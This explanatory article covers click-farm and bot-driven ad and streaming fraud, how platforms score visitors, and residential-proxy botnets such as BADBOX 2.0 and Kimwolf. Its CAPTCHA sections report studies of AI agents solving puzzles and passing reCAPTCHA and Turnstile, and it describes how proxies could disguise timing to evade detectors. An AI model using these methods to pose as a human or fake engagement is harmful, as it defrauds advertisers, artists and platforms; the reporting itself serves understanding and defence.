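# How AI could amplify click-farm and bot-driven fraud, and why platforms struggle to tell human from automated engagement

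## What is fake engagement, and how does it make money?

Fake engagement is clicks, views, likes, follows, streams or comments that people or programs produce for payment or influence, without any interest in the content. It exists because websites and apps distribute money and attention by counting these actions. An advertiser pays for a click, a music service pays for a play, and a social network shows a post to more people once enough accounts have liked it. The server can't observe interest directly. It receives only a request from a browser or phone, so it also counts a good enough imitation of that request.

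Fraudsters fake whatever events earn money. Daswani and Stoppelman point out in *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A* that click fraud did not exist before advertisers began paying by the click. Advertisers previously paid for readership, so fraudsters inflated page views instead. AI matters to this fraud mainly because it can change the cost of imitating an interested person relative to what the imitation earns. The earnings are easier to determine than the cost.

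### One click, from advertiser to website owner

A shoe shop might pay $1 each time someone clicks on its ad. The shop buys the ad through Google Ads, Google's service for advertisers, and the ad appears on a small recipe site whose owner rents out space through AdSense, Google's service for website owners. Google Ads keeps 15 cents of each dollar on average. The site owner gets 80% of the remaining 85 cents, or 68 cents, and AdSense keeps the other 17. Taylor (2023), Google's vice president for ads, described this split in *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*, and Google's current help page, *AdSense revenue share*, gives the same percentages.

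Now suppose the recipe site belongs to a fraudster who arranges 1,000 clicks on its ads. The advertisers owe $1,000, and the fraudster's share is $680, even if the site has no readers. The scheme is profitable as long as each click costs less than 68 cents to produce and Google does not spot the fraud before paying out.

Fraudsters earn money from the clicks Google misses, and in the short run so does Google, whose cut of those 1,000 clicks is $320. Daswani and Stoppelman, writing as Google employees, stress the opposing incentive, which is that advertisers get less for their money if search engines fail to identify such clicks and credit advertisers for them. According to Google's *Prevent invalid clicks and impressions*, filters and human reviewers analyse all ad clicks, advertisers pay nothing for the invalid ones that Google filters out, and site owners who click on their own ads may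 lose their accounts. PPC Land's *Invalid traffic*, a trade-press explainer, reports that when Google catches a click only after sending the invoice, the advertiser gets a credit on a later bill.

AdSense used to pay site owners mainly per click, but Taylor announced a move to paying per impression, meaning each time an ad appears. According to Google, the 2024 changes apply to display ads on ordinary pages but not to AdSense's search ads. Loading a page with display ads therefore earns the site owner something even if nobody clicks. But many advertisers still pay Google by the click and would presumably bid little for space that nobody clicks on, so a fraudster still has reason to fake some clicks as well as views.

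### Other reasons to fake a count

Some people click on ads to use up a competitor's budget. A plumber who spends $100 a day on ads at $5 a click runs out after twenty clicks. If a competitor makes those twenty clicks before lunch, the plumber's ad disappears for the rest of the day and the competitor picks up the real customers. Daswani and Stoppelman describe this as one of two basic abuses of pay-per-click advertising, the other being site owners clicking on ads on their own sites. It is hard to investigate because no ad network pays the culprit. Google's list of invalid activity, as PPC Land summarises it, also includes repeatedly loading a rival's ad without clicking on it to lower its clickthrough rate.

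Fake engagement can earn streaming royalties much as it earns ad revenue. Music services generally divide a pool of money among rights holders according to plays, so a fraudster can upload tracks, have bots or hired listeners play them, and collect royalties. Because the pool is shared, most of the loss falls on other musicians. The accounts needed for this are sold openly. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) describes an index of vendors who sell phone verification for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms, including music and video streaming services.

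Some customers buy fake engagement to look popular. Influencers, people who earn money by promoting products to their followers, have a reason to buy followers because advertisers choose whom to pay partly by audience size. *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts* (Huang and Liu, 2025) models this as a signalling game in which both high- and low-quality influencers can buy fake followers to look more popular. Here too, the advertiser pays to reach people who don't exist. The seller of the followers is paid up front and takes no part in deceiving advertisers.

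People also buy engagement because social feeds and some search engines use it to rank items, so bought likes can bring real viewers. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, describes bots that stir up controversy to "harvest clicks and game the algorithms". The buyers can be scammers, brands or governments, and they often share suppliers. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the other content that the purchased accounts promoted was mostly cryptocurrency scams and commercial promotions, along with a growing amount of political material, including posts that praised China's military.

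### What the market charges

Surfshark's *Fake engagement* (2026) gives recent list prices. Surfshark sells VPNs, which route customers' traffic through the provider's servers, so it has an interest in making the internet sound dangerous, but its method is simple. It collected advertised prices from two websites that sell engagement for five large platforms and averaged the prices where both sold the same thing.

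| Per 1,000 | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Views | $1.40 (TikTok) | $6.70 (YouTube) |
| Likes | about $10 | about $25 |
| Followers or subscribers | $14 | $78 (YouTube) |
| Shares | $17 (YouTube) | $68 (TikTok) |
| Comments | $93 (YouTube) | $287 (Facebook) |

YouTube is the odd one out for followers; on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and X, 1,000 cost between $14 and $20.

In *Cost of fake engagement on social media isn't the issue* (Davison, 2026), Surfshark's chief security officer, Tomas Stamulis, explains the price gap between views and comments. A bot can produce a view without a trusted account, and the view stays on the counter after the platform deletes the bot. A comment has to get past spam filters that look for repetition, which Stamulis says takes AI combined with human input, and it disappears along with the account that posted it. Text-writing AI could therefore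 cut the cost of comments more than that of anything else in the table.

Buyers who shop around pay far less than the prices in Surfshark's survey. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues at a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga bought engagement for 126 of their own posts on seven platforms as a test. The engagement came from 30,011 different fake accounts. The researchers found that €10 would buy 156,000 views on X, or about six cents per thousand, which is roughly a twentieth of the cheapest price Surfshark found. The two shops that Surfshark sampled may charge amateurs more. Either way, the list prices are better read as the most an organised buyer would pay.

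Most of the fake engagement the researchers bought also lasted. After four weeks, 84% of the engagement bought on Instagram was still there, compared with 43% on X. On the Russian network VKontakte, about 70% remained even though the platform had deleted 96% of the accounts involved.

This market depends on a second market in fake accounts. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, so each fake account needs a phone number, and vendors run farms of thousands of SIM cards to supply them. The University of Cambridge team found that in the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. When the team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and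 over 90% with another. Much of the difference depended on whether the number belonged to a physical SIM card or to a bulk supplier of virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. A Surfshark survey (2026) noted that finished accounts cost more if they are older, have friends or come from a desirable country.

The known sellers of fake engagement do not get rich from it. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced payments for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues and estimated that one provider, apparently Russian, took in $265,261 over two years, and another, apparently British, took in $123,714. The investigators could follow only four of the researchers' ten payments from end to end, so the true size of the trade is unknown.

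### Who or what does the clicking

Every visit to a website comes from an IP address, a number that identifies the visitor's internet connection to the site. A VPN replaces the customer's address with that of its own server. A residential proxy sends the customer's traffic through someone else's home connection, so the visit seems to come from an ordinary household. Most ways of producing fake engagement differ in how they get addresses and devices, and in what those cost.

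A **click farm** pays people to produce fake engagement by hand. Google's *A new case study on botnet-based click fraud* (2007) mentions low-paid workers who click on ads all day. Paid-to-click websites are a looser version, sending members lists of pages to visit and paying them a tiny share of the proceeds. Daswani and Stoppelman note that many of these sites double as pyramid schemes. Click farms tend to be in poor countries because their main cost is wages. Each visit looks normal because a person makes it, but platforms can detect a farm when otherwise unconnected accounts visit the same pages in the same hours and then do nothing a customer would do.

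Simple scripts are at the other end. A **bot** is a program that acts on a website or app in place of a person, and once someone has written it, another thousand clicks cost next to nothing. Cheap bots are the easiest to recognise, because they often run from data centres, where few people browse, and may lack parts of a normal browser. Daswani and Stoppelman found that the click programs then on sale used proxies to vary their addresses, but that this usually didn't hide them. Running bots on a large scale can make up for much of this weakness. Methbot, a scheme that ran from 2014 to 2016, rented more than 1,900 servers and impersonated over 5,000 websites, according to PPC Land.

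A **phone farm** uses racks of real phones instead of imitation browsers. A central system runs the phones, with few or no people tapping them. Each account costs more than a script's because the operator has to buy and maintain handsets and SIM cards. A raid in Thailand in June 2017 uncovered hundreds of phones and several hundred thousand SIM cards, all used to build up likes and views. Each phone passes many technical checks because it is genuine, but hundreds of them share a room, an owner and a list of targets, which can expose them.

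The remaining route is to hijack other people's devices. A **botnet** is a set of devices that an outsider controls without their owners' knowledge, so the victims pay for the hardware, the electricity and the home internet address. Clickbot.A, which Daswani and Stoppelman analyzed, is the best-documented early case. In mid-May 2006 a security researcher found its control panel, which had no password, and counted just over 100 infected computers. A month later there were more than 100,000. Some owners had installed a trojan disguised as a game, and the operator probably also paid or bartered with someone who already ran a botnet. When the researcher tested the program with 24 antivirus scanners, 17 failed to detect it.

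The operator built small fake search engines and signed them up as partners of second-tier search companies that showed Google's ads. The infected computers visited the fake search engines, followed links to pages with ads, and clicked the ads. The advertiser would then pay Google, which would keep a share and pay the second-tier company, which would keep a share and pay the operator. The operator spread a few clicks per computer over many partners, which kept each stream of income too small to stand out.

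Daswani and Stoppelman put an upper bound on the damage. If 100,000 computers made 20 clicks each, one click in ten led to a page with Google ads, half of the clicks there landed on a Google ad, and an ad click cost $0.50, then

100,000 × 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $50,000.

That is one paid click, or 50 cents, per infected computer, before the intermediaries took their cut. The last two inputs were deliberately high, but the figure leaves out the fees that pornography sites paid the operator for referred visitors. Google says it marked every click that fitted the pattern as invalid, and it never published the actual sum. The botnet's unfinished features and early version numbers suggested it was a prototype. Later botnets were bigger. One of them, 3ve, infected more than 1.7 million machines, and US prosecutors unsealed charges over it in 2018.

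Each machine in such a botnet earns little because it clicks rarely, which also makes the botnet hard to clean up. A computer that clicks on something every quarter of an hour does not slow down, so its owner has no reason to suspect an infection. Daswani and Stoppelman expected that members of paid-to-click sites might one day run such software on purpose. Schemes that combine people and software are now common. For example, some comment sellers have a person check what an AI wrote, and some bot operators buy phone numbers from SIM farms.

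### How the advertising industry sorts it

To decide which clicks to bill, advertisers and ad networks use a wider category than fraud. **Invalid traffic** is any activity that should not count towards what an advertiser pays for, whoever caused it and for whatever reason. It includes a search engine's crawler loading an ad and the second click of an accidental double-click. The definition comes from the Media Rating Council, the US body that audits audience measurement, and the current text is its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020).

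The Council divides invalid traffic into two types by how hard it is to detect. General invalid traffic can be removed with lists and routine checks. It includes traffic from known data-centre addresses, crawlers that identify themselves, and browsers that cannot display an image. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis, several pieces of evidence or human investigators to detect. It includes click farms, hijacked devices, bots that pose as people, and proxies set up to manipulate counts. It does not include people who collect points for watching ads under an openly disclosed reward scheme.

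The Council expects some sophisticated types of invalid traffic to become general ones as the industry compiles lists of them. Every measurement company that wants the Council's accreditation must filter general invalid traffic, but filtering the sophisticated kind is only "strongly encouraged" and is accredited separately. An advertiser can therefore have a properly audited report even though nobody has looked for click farms or botnets.

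*2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024) kept this structure and added requirements, including what to do when privacy rules hide the addresses and device details that filters rely on. Companies report traffic they cannot judge for that reason as unknown, neither valid nor invalid. The Council has also begun work on standards for AI in measurement, including on invalid traffic. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first draft is due for public comment in early 2027 and will supplement the existing rules.

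## What signals do platforms use to tell people from programs?

A platform cannot observe a visitor's interest, so it judges each visit by the traces it leaves. A **detector** is a rule or trained model that scores a session or account as human or automated. Suppose a person or a program opens the recipe site from the previous section and clicks on the shoe ad. Detectors can examine the visitor's internet address, browser, movements and account history, and the site may also ask the visitor to solve a puzzle.

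### The internet address

A server receives a visitor's IP address with the first request, before the page loads. It can use the address to look up who owns the network (a home broadband provider, a mobile carrier or a data centre), roughly where the visitor is, and whether the address has a bad record. Google keeps denylists of addresses and watches for suspicious amounts of traffic from a single user.

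Checking IP addresses is cheap but coarse, since a university or mobile carrier can put thousands of people behind one address. The check worked as long as bots ran from data centres. Fraudsters now need household or phone addresses, which residential proxies and hijacked devices supply.

### The browser and the device

Every browser sends a label with its name and version, and scripts on the page can read the screen size, the fonts and how the machine draws a test image or processes sound. Together, these details form a **fingerprint**, which a site can use to recognise a browser or device. Platforms use fingerprints to spot one machine behind many accounts and to look for signs of automation. Bots often run in a headless browser, which loads pages without opening a window, and automation software tends to leave behind properties that an ordinary browser lacks.

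*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) measured how widely sites use these checks. The study loaded the front pages of 10,000 popular websites from a German data centre, using Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, each with and without a visible window. The refusal rate was about 7% for Firefox in either mode and for Chromium with a window, but 15% for Chromium without one, known as headless Chromium. About three-quarters of the sites that refused only headless Chromium did so because of its label. On 46% of the sites that loaded properly, scripts looked for at least one property that only automated browsers have, so many sites evidently collect such evidence without refusing anyone, at least on the front page.

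A faker now needs either a real browser on a real device or a forgery in which all the details agree with each other.

### Movement and timing

**Behavioural signals** are measurements of how someone moves, taps, types, scrolls and pauses. A person's cursor drifts, curves and slows down near a button, while a crude script puts the cursor on the button at once and repeats its clicks at identical intervals. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) lists cursor paths, scroll rhythm and typing cadence among the inputs to modern visitor scores.

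Ad networks also look at what happens around the click. *Click Fraud in Digital Advertising*, a guide from the bot-detection vendor HUMAN Security, lists rapid, repetitive clicking and a high click rate followed by no activity on the advertiser's page as warning signs. Some fake clicks arrive when no ad has appeared, so a filter that examines only ad views can't stop them. LinkedIn added HUMAN's separate click check to its ad network in April 2025, and HUMAN says detection improved over the next four months.

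To pass as a real shopper, a faker has to move the mouse or touch the screen like a person and then browse as if interested in the product, such as a pair of shoes. A click farm can easily produce the movements because its workers are human, but imitating interest takes up paid working time.

### The account's past

A platform can also check how long an account has existed and whether the browser using it holds the cookies and stored data that ordinary use leaves behind. Real users build up this history through normal activity, while a fraudster has to spend months building it, or buy or steal it.

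*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an account's history can matter. The study tested AI agents, programs in which an AI model reads the screen or page and decides what to do next, against live defences. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them anything, rejected two of the agents in all 20 attempts when they used a newly created account. The same agents got through at least 18 times out of 20 in a browser with a long-used account. Results on Turnstile, Cloudflare's rival service, depended much less on the account and more on how the agent controlled the browser. The benefit of an established history also carried over from one agent to another, which helps to explain why older accounts cost more.

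Platforms compare accounts with one another as well, mainly to find click farms.

### The puzzle

If doubt remains, a site may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The search engine AltaVista put distorted text in front of its submission form in 1997. As programs got better at reading distorted text, designers moved on to grids of photographs and then to small logic games. Rijo describes the original idea as economic, since each puzzle should take a person almost no effort but make mass abuse by programs unprofitable.

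The assumptions that people can solve CAPTCHAs and that programs can't have both weakened. United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI* cites tests in which people failed text puzzles 8.66% of the time on the first attempt, and nearly 30% of the time when capital letters mattered. Rijo reports a 2023 study in which people solved between 50% and 84% of distorted-text puzzles and programs solved almost all of them.

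Newer puzzles stayed difficult for AI a little longer. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, a collection of 20 modern puzzle types published in 2025, people solved 93.3% and every AI agent fell far short. By February 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved an animal-selection puzzle every time and a bingo-like one 80% to 90% of the time. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), specialised training raised one open model's score from 39.3% to 84.2% on a mixed set of puzzles, compared with 56.8% for GPT-5.4.

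Some puzzles now check how the visitor reached the answer as well as the answer itself. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight puzzle types with and without this check. With it, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle is meant to be solved.

| Model | Only the answer counts | Actions count too |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
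| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

The advantage did not last long. Four months later, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 with added tooling passed 80% of puzzles that check behaviour.

Designers have also tried new kinds of puzzle. Liu and colleagues built 27 types around things that agents do badly, such as combining clues that appear at different moments, and the models they tested scored in single digits. The most recent attempt, *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), has 125 tasks about three-dimensional space, such as getting a sofa around a corner. People solved 94.1% of them, taking 33 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%.

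That gap is real, but it is a weak barrier because a program that fails one puzzle in four can often try another. Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50% pass rate by programs is a critical failure for a defence. Sites also have to generate puzzles automatically so that nobody can memorise the answers, but the same generator can produce training examples. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 worked solutions from their own generator, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%.

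Results depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in the middle column above, scored between 2.8% and 25.9% on five other puzzle collections in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of a Claude model that Anthropic restricts access to because it is so capable. The model had to pick the odd shape out of a set and went back and forth until the puzzle expired.

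Fraudsters don't need an AI model that can solve CAPTCHAs, though, because they can pay a service to solve them. Ousat and colleagues tested seven such services, some apparently using human workers. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2, the version with a tickbox and image grids, in every trial. They charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles, so each one costs at most half a cent to solve, while the fake click on the shoe ad earns the site owner 68 cents. The clicker may not even face a CAPTCHA, because Google forbids advertisers to put one in front of the page an ad leads to.

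### What has replaced the puzzle

Most sites that use these services have moved to invisible scoring. Ousat and colleagues searched 350,174 popular web pages for the four main services and found one on 35,786 sites. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of these. It gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means probably human, and most sites set the cut-off at 0.5. Google has since made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense. The paid solving services, which are reliable against puzzles, passed reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time on average. Ousat and colleagues suggest that this is because the score depends on session history, which an outside solver doesn't have.

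Turnstile also works in the background, by testing the browser. Cloudflare says, according to Rijo, that Turnstile cut the company's use of puzzles by 91% and the average wait from 32 seconds to about one. But six of the seven solving services offered to pass Turnstile, and all six succeeded every time, so removing the puzzle does not by itself make a check harder to beat. Other systems make the visitor's computer do a small calculation, which adds up to a lot of computing over millions of visits. Others rely on the device's maker to vouch for the device.

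### How signals combine into a score

No single signal is conclusive, so detectors add them up. The basic rule comes from probability theory:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of signal 1 × likelihood ratio of signal 2 × …

The prior odds come from the **base rate**, the share of all sessions or accounts that are fake. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times as common the signal is among fake sessions or accounts as among real ones.

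Suppose 5% of visits to the recipe site are fake, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that 30% of fake visits and 5% of real ones come from a proxy address, a ratio of 6, and that 40% of fake visits and 10% of real ones show machine-like timing, a ratio of 4. A visit with both signals then has odds of

(1/19) × 6 × 4 = 24/19.

That is 24 fake visits for every 19 real ones, so the probability that the visit is fake is 24/43, or about 56%. A signal that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1, and if both signals have that ratio, the probability stays at 5%. Fakers try to match real visitors on each signal because a signal with a ratio of 1 has no effect on the calculation.

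Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that among real visits, and separately among fake ones, having one signal doesn't make the other more or less likely. In practice, signals often share a cause. For example, many of the real people on proxy addresses might be office workers using a remote desktop, which makes their cursors jump. If 40% of the real people on proxies showed machine-like timing, the same share as the fakes, then timing wouldn't help classify a visitor already known to be on a proxy. The probability that the visitor is fake would stay at 24%, but a detector that multiplied by both ratios would still report 56%.

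Detectors can also miss bots whose details look harmless separately but make no sense together. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits to a test site from 20 sellers of supposedly undetectable traffic and recorded half a million requests. On average, 53% got past one commercial detector and 45% got past another. Many of the bots had altered their fingerprints, often inconsistently. For example, a visitor might have a phone's name but a desktop computer's screen. Checking for such inconsistencies cut the evasion rates by 45% to 48%, while correctly passing 96.8% of traffic from real users.

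Commercial detectors therefore examine many details at once. Gundelach and colleagues found that, on the sites with the most aggressive blocking, Cloudflare's scripts looked for an average of 13 traces of automation and collected eight kinds of fingerprint data in a single run.

### What happens after the score

The platform's best response then depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the example above, 19 of every 43 visits with both signals come from real people, so blocking all 43 would turn away many readers. Showing a puzzle would only annoy them, and leaving their clicks off the advertiser's bill wouldn't affect them at all, although the site owner would lose income. Sites tend to block or challenge visitors who try to log in or open an account. Ad networks can let the visit go ahead and adjust the bill later.

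Google says more than 200 automated filters remove most invalid traffic immediately or soon afterwards. When a filter finds suspicious traffic but the evidence is inconclusive, the system collects data for days or weeks, and then human reviewers decide whether the traffic is invalid. If it is, Google may withhold the site owner's payment. Where possible, it credits advertisers for that month and often for the previous one. It suspends site owners who seem to have caused the problem by accident, and it can disable the accounts of deliberate or repeat offenders, who may appeal. Google also uses HUMAN as an extra check in Ad Manager, its service for publishers.

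Delay probably also helps because a faker who is denied payment weeks later learns much less about which attempts fail than one who is blocked at once.

### Google's use of AI

Platforms have used machine learning to filter traffic for years. More recently, they have begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to inspect the places where ads appear. The most often quoted result is a 40% reduction in one kind of invalid traffic, which Bjorke (2025) announced in *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*. Bjorke manages Google's ad traffic quality products, and the figure comes from the company's internal data for December 2023 to October 2024.

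According to PPC Land's *Google deploys Gemini AI to combat ad fraud with 40% reduction*, the 40% figure comes from a pilot on mobile traffic. Google's models browsed apps and websites much as a user would, took screenshots, and looked for hidden ads, unexpected pop-ups and layouts that cause accidental clicks. Human reviewers then checked the cases the system flagged.

The 40% is the drop in invalid traffic from what Google calls "deceptive or disruptive" ad serving, not a measure of how well Google recognises bots or click farms. The models evaluated the page rather than the visitor, so they would not detect a bot clicking on a properly placed ad on an ordinary-looking recipe site. Bjorke's post also doesn't say how much of all invalid traffic came from deceptive or disruptive ads. If they caused a tenth of it, a 40% cut would have reduced the total by 4%.

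## Why do home internet addresses and hijacked devices weaken those checks?

Checking a visitor's address works only when fraudsters and customers connect from different places. Suppose the fraudster who owns the recipe site lives abroad and wants the clicks on the shoe ad to look American. The traffic can take three main routes, and the ad network sees something different on each.

### Three routes to the same ad

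The simplest method is for a fraudster to rent servers in a data centre and run bots on them, with or without a VPN. A site can identify the hosting firm from the address, and security companies also keep lists of the servers that VPN services use. Many real people use VPNs for work or privacy, so a careful site treats such an address as a warning, not proof of fraud.

A residential proxy gets around those lists by using a household's address. The bot runs on the fraudster's own machine but sends its requests to the proxy company, which passes them to one of its exit devices, perhaps a cheap TV box in a house in Ohio. The box opens a connection to the recipe site and relays data in both directions. The connection comes from an Ohio family's address, but the browser details the site receives are the fraudster's, because the box forwards encrypted data that it cannot read. In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi,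 Dacier and colleagues confirmed on four commercial proxy services that the encryption runs all the way from the customer to the website.

A hijacked device can also click on ads itself. An attacker who controls the TV box can make it open the recipe site in a hidden window and click on the ad. The address, device and browser all belong to the household, and the visit doesn't pass through anyone else's machine.

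| What the site can see | Data centre or VPN | Residential proxy | Program on the household's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | A hosting or VPN company's | A household's | A household's |
| Browser and device | The fraudster's | The fraudster's | The household's |
| Extra delay from relaying | None that the timing test below picks up | Usually large | None |
| Best remaining clue | The address | The delay, or details that don't match | What this device and others like it do |

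### Why sites hesitate to block a home address

Blocking the Ohio address would stop the fraudster's bot, but it would also block the family, who probably don't know that their TV box relays traffic. Google (2026) warns owners of such devices that services may flag or block their legitimate traffic. This can also affect people who never owned an infected device. Lumen, a US telecoms company that runs a large part of the internet's backbone, gives the example of a phone with proxy software that joins a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and turns the shop's connection into an exit point.

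Home internet addresses also change. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Synthient saw about 12 million different addresses a week from Kimwolf, a botnet of roughly 2 million devices. That is about six addresses per device per week, so blocking an infected device's address may block the next household that gets it.

Platforms also face a very large number of these addresses. Spur, a company that tracks proxies, told Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, that it had seen 250 million different residential proxy addresses in 90 days. Oxylabs, one of the sellers on Spur's list, says its own pool grew far more slowly than Spur's figures suggest. Lumen counts only networks that it attributes to malware or deception, and still finds nearly 20 million addresses a day across more than 30 botnets.

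Fraudsters pay well for addresses that sites are reluctant to block. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) reports that a single US home address rents for up to $95 for two weeks, compared with $0.30 for an Eastern European one. At $95, the recipe-site owner, who earns 68 cents a click, would need 140 clicks to break even, and ten clicks a day from one household would look strange. The large proxy services instead sell traffic by the gigabyte at very low prices, according to Lumen, and draw on millions of addresses, so no single address has to produce many clicks.

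### How a site can recognise a proxy

Sites can still use address lists if the lists are kept current. Prosopo, a company that sells bot detection, says it rents from the major proxy services and records their exit addresses as they rotate. But fraudsters can check reputation scores too. Lumen found an open folder belonging to a card fraudster in Vietnam, who had been checking rented addresses against a commercial fraud score and choosing ones near the cardholders' homes. Lists therefore catch careless proxy customers more often than careful ones.

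A site can also look for signs that a visitor is using two machines. The exit device opens the connection, while the fraudster's browser supplies everything sent through it. Operating systems open connections in slightly different ways, so a visitor who claims to be using an iPhone may arrive over a connection that looks like it came from an Android box. Prosopo says it checks these connection details, which a script in the visitor's browser can't change.

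The best-studied test compares two delays that occur before a page loads. During the connection handshake, the site sends a short reply and times how long the other machine takes to acknowledge it. The site then sends its part of the encryption set-up and times how long the visitor's browser takes to answer. An ordinary reader's device answers both, so the two waits are about equal. On a proxied visit, the TV box answers the handshake, but only the fraudster's distant browser can answer the encrypted exchange, so the second wait is longer.

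Suppose a signal takes 30 milliseconds to go from the site to the Ohio box and back, and another 180 milliseconds to go from the box through the proxy company to the fraudster and back. Then

connection handshake = 30 ms

encrypted exchange = 30 + 180 = 210 ms

gap = 210 − 30 = 180 ms.

Each exchange in the family's own visits to the recipe site would take about 30 milliseconds, leaving almost no gap. The distance between the site and the house cancels out, so the test works equally well for near and distant households. Because the test checks each connection separately, the site can discard the fraudster's click and still serve the family at the same address.

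Chiapponi and colleagues tried this for 110 days in early 2022. They rented 22 machines in 11 places worldwide and had them contact one another directly and through the four proxy services, which gave 92.7 million usable connections. The gap was 20 milliseconds or less for 97% of the direct connections. With a cut-off of 50 milliseconds, the test wrongly flagged 0.04% of direct connections and missed 1.93% of proxied ones, and the published accuracy was 99.01%. The false positive rate would probably be higher for ordinary users, because the direct connections ran between well-connected data centres, not over weak mobile signals or crowded home Wi-Fi.

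The gap shrinks when the customer, proxy and website are close together. In *Towards Detecting and Geolocalizing Web Scrapers with Round Trip Time Measurements*, Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard examined cases where the customer and the website were in one place and the proxy's machines were within 1,000 kilometres. The test still caught 76.9% of these cases, which made up only 0.07% of proxied connections. A travel-technology company has since adopted the test, and over two months its analysts used the gap in 74% of their investigations.

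The test does not catch VPNs. A VPN carries the whole connection through, so the same distant machine answers both exchanges and there is no gap to measure. Sites can often recognise the VPN server's address anyway.

### Can proxies hide the delay?

Chiapponi and colleagues thought this unlikely. Proxy companies don't control the operating systems of the devices they use, so they can't easily slow down the handshake. They could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but then customers would have to trust them with its contents.

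Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond RTT* that proxies could also evade detection by disguising the timing of their traffic. They ran EarnApp, an app from the proxy company Bright Data that pays people to share their connections, and recorded its traffic over 15 months. They then simulated a proxy that changes the timing of what it relays to resemble ordinary browsing. A published detector that relied heavily on the timing gap had caught 99% of proxied connections, but caught 8% in the simulation. Ali and colleagues say nobody has yet observed proxy companies using such sophisticated evasion, and they suspect this is because internet providers have not yet cracked down on them.

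They also trained a detector for websites, using the sizes and timing of the first 20 packets of each connection. It caught about 98% of proxied connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. But it still relied most on timing, and they did not test this version against a proxy that disguises its timing.

Even with such low error rates, the detector makes many mistakes if proxied traffic is rare. One of the test sets had 2,000 direct connections and 10 proxied ones, a base rate of about 0.5%. The detector caught all 10 proxied connections and wrongly flagged 4 direct ones, so the share of its flags that were correct was

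10 / (10 + 4) = 71%.

With 100 proxied connections instead of 10, the figure was 96%. A site with few proxied visits would therefore do better to use the result as one signal among several. Even a correct flag doesn't prove that a click is fake, since companies also use proxies to collect prices or check where their ads appear.

### When the household's own device does the clicking

None of this helps if the program runs on the TV box itself. The box answers both the handshake and the encrypted exchange in about 30 milliseconds, because it is the visitor's machine. The address is a real home internet address, and the connection comes from the device the browser reports. A detector then has to rely on behaviour, the pages the device visits and similarities between devices.

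BADBOX 2.0 used both home internet addresses and hijacked devices. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* describes a botnet of more than a million consumer devices, up from 74,000 in the first BADBOX. The devices included phones, tablets, TV boxes, digital projectors and car entertainment systems. Some came with the malware installed, some downloaded it when first switched on, and others got it from infected copies of apps on unofficial marketplaces.

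The operators made money by loading ads that nobody could see and by selling access to the devices as residential proxies. According to HUMAN Security's *Unboxing BADBOX 2.0*, they also sent devices to low-quality websites to click on the ads there, which earned money for the sites' owners, as in the recipe-site scheme but using strangers' televisions. HUMAN's researchers saw infected devices working through a "playlist" of such sites. A shared playlist can reveal a botnet even when no single visit looks wrong.

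Estimates of the BadBox 2.0 botnet's size vary. In June 2025, the FBI reported millions of infected devices, and HUMAN Security described the threat as ongoing. In July 2025, Google announced a lawsuit in New York against the operators and put the number at over 10 million (*We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet*, 2025). All of these devices ran the free, open-source version of Android without Google's certification or the security protections that come with it.

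### Kimwolf, a botnet that spread through proxies

Kimwolf grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru. According to Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Aisuru began in August 2024 by infecting devices such as routers and cameras, and the move to Android TV boxes came in about August 2025. By January 2026 Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices, two-thirds of them TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The largest numbers were in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia.

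Its operators reached most of these boxes by using residential proxy services to connect back into the exit devices, many of which had a maintenance interface that anyone could use without a password. Investigators suspect that many of the boxes came with proxy software already installed. A household whose TV box began as a proxy could therefore end up with a second set of intruders, who had full control of the device.

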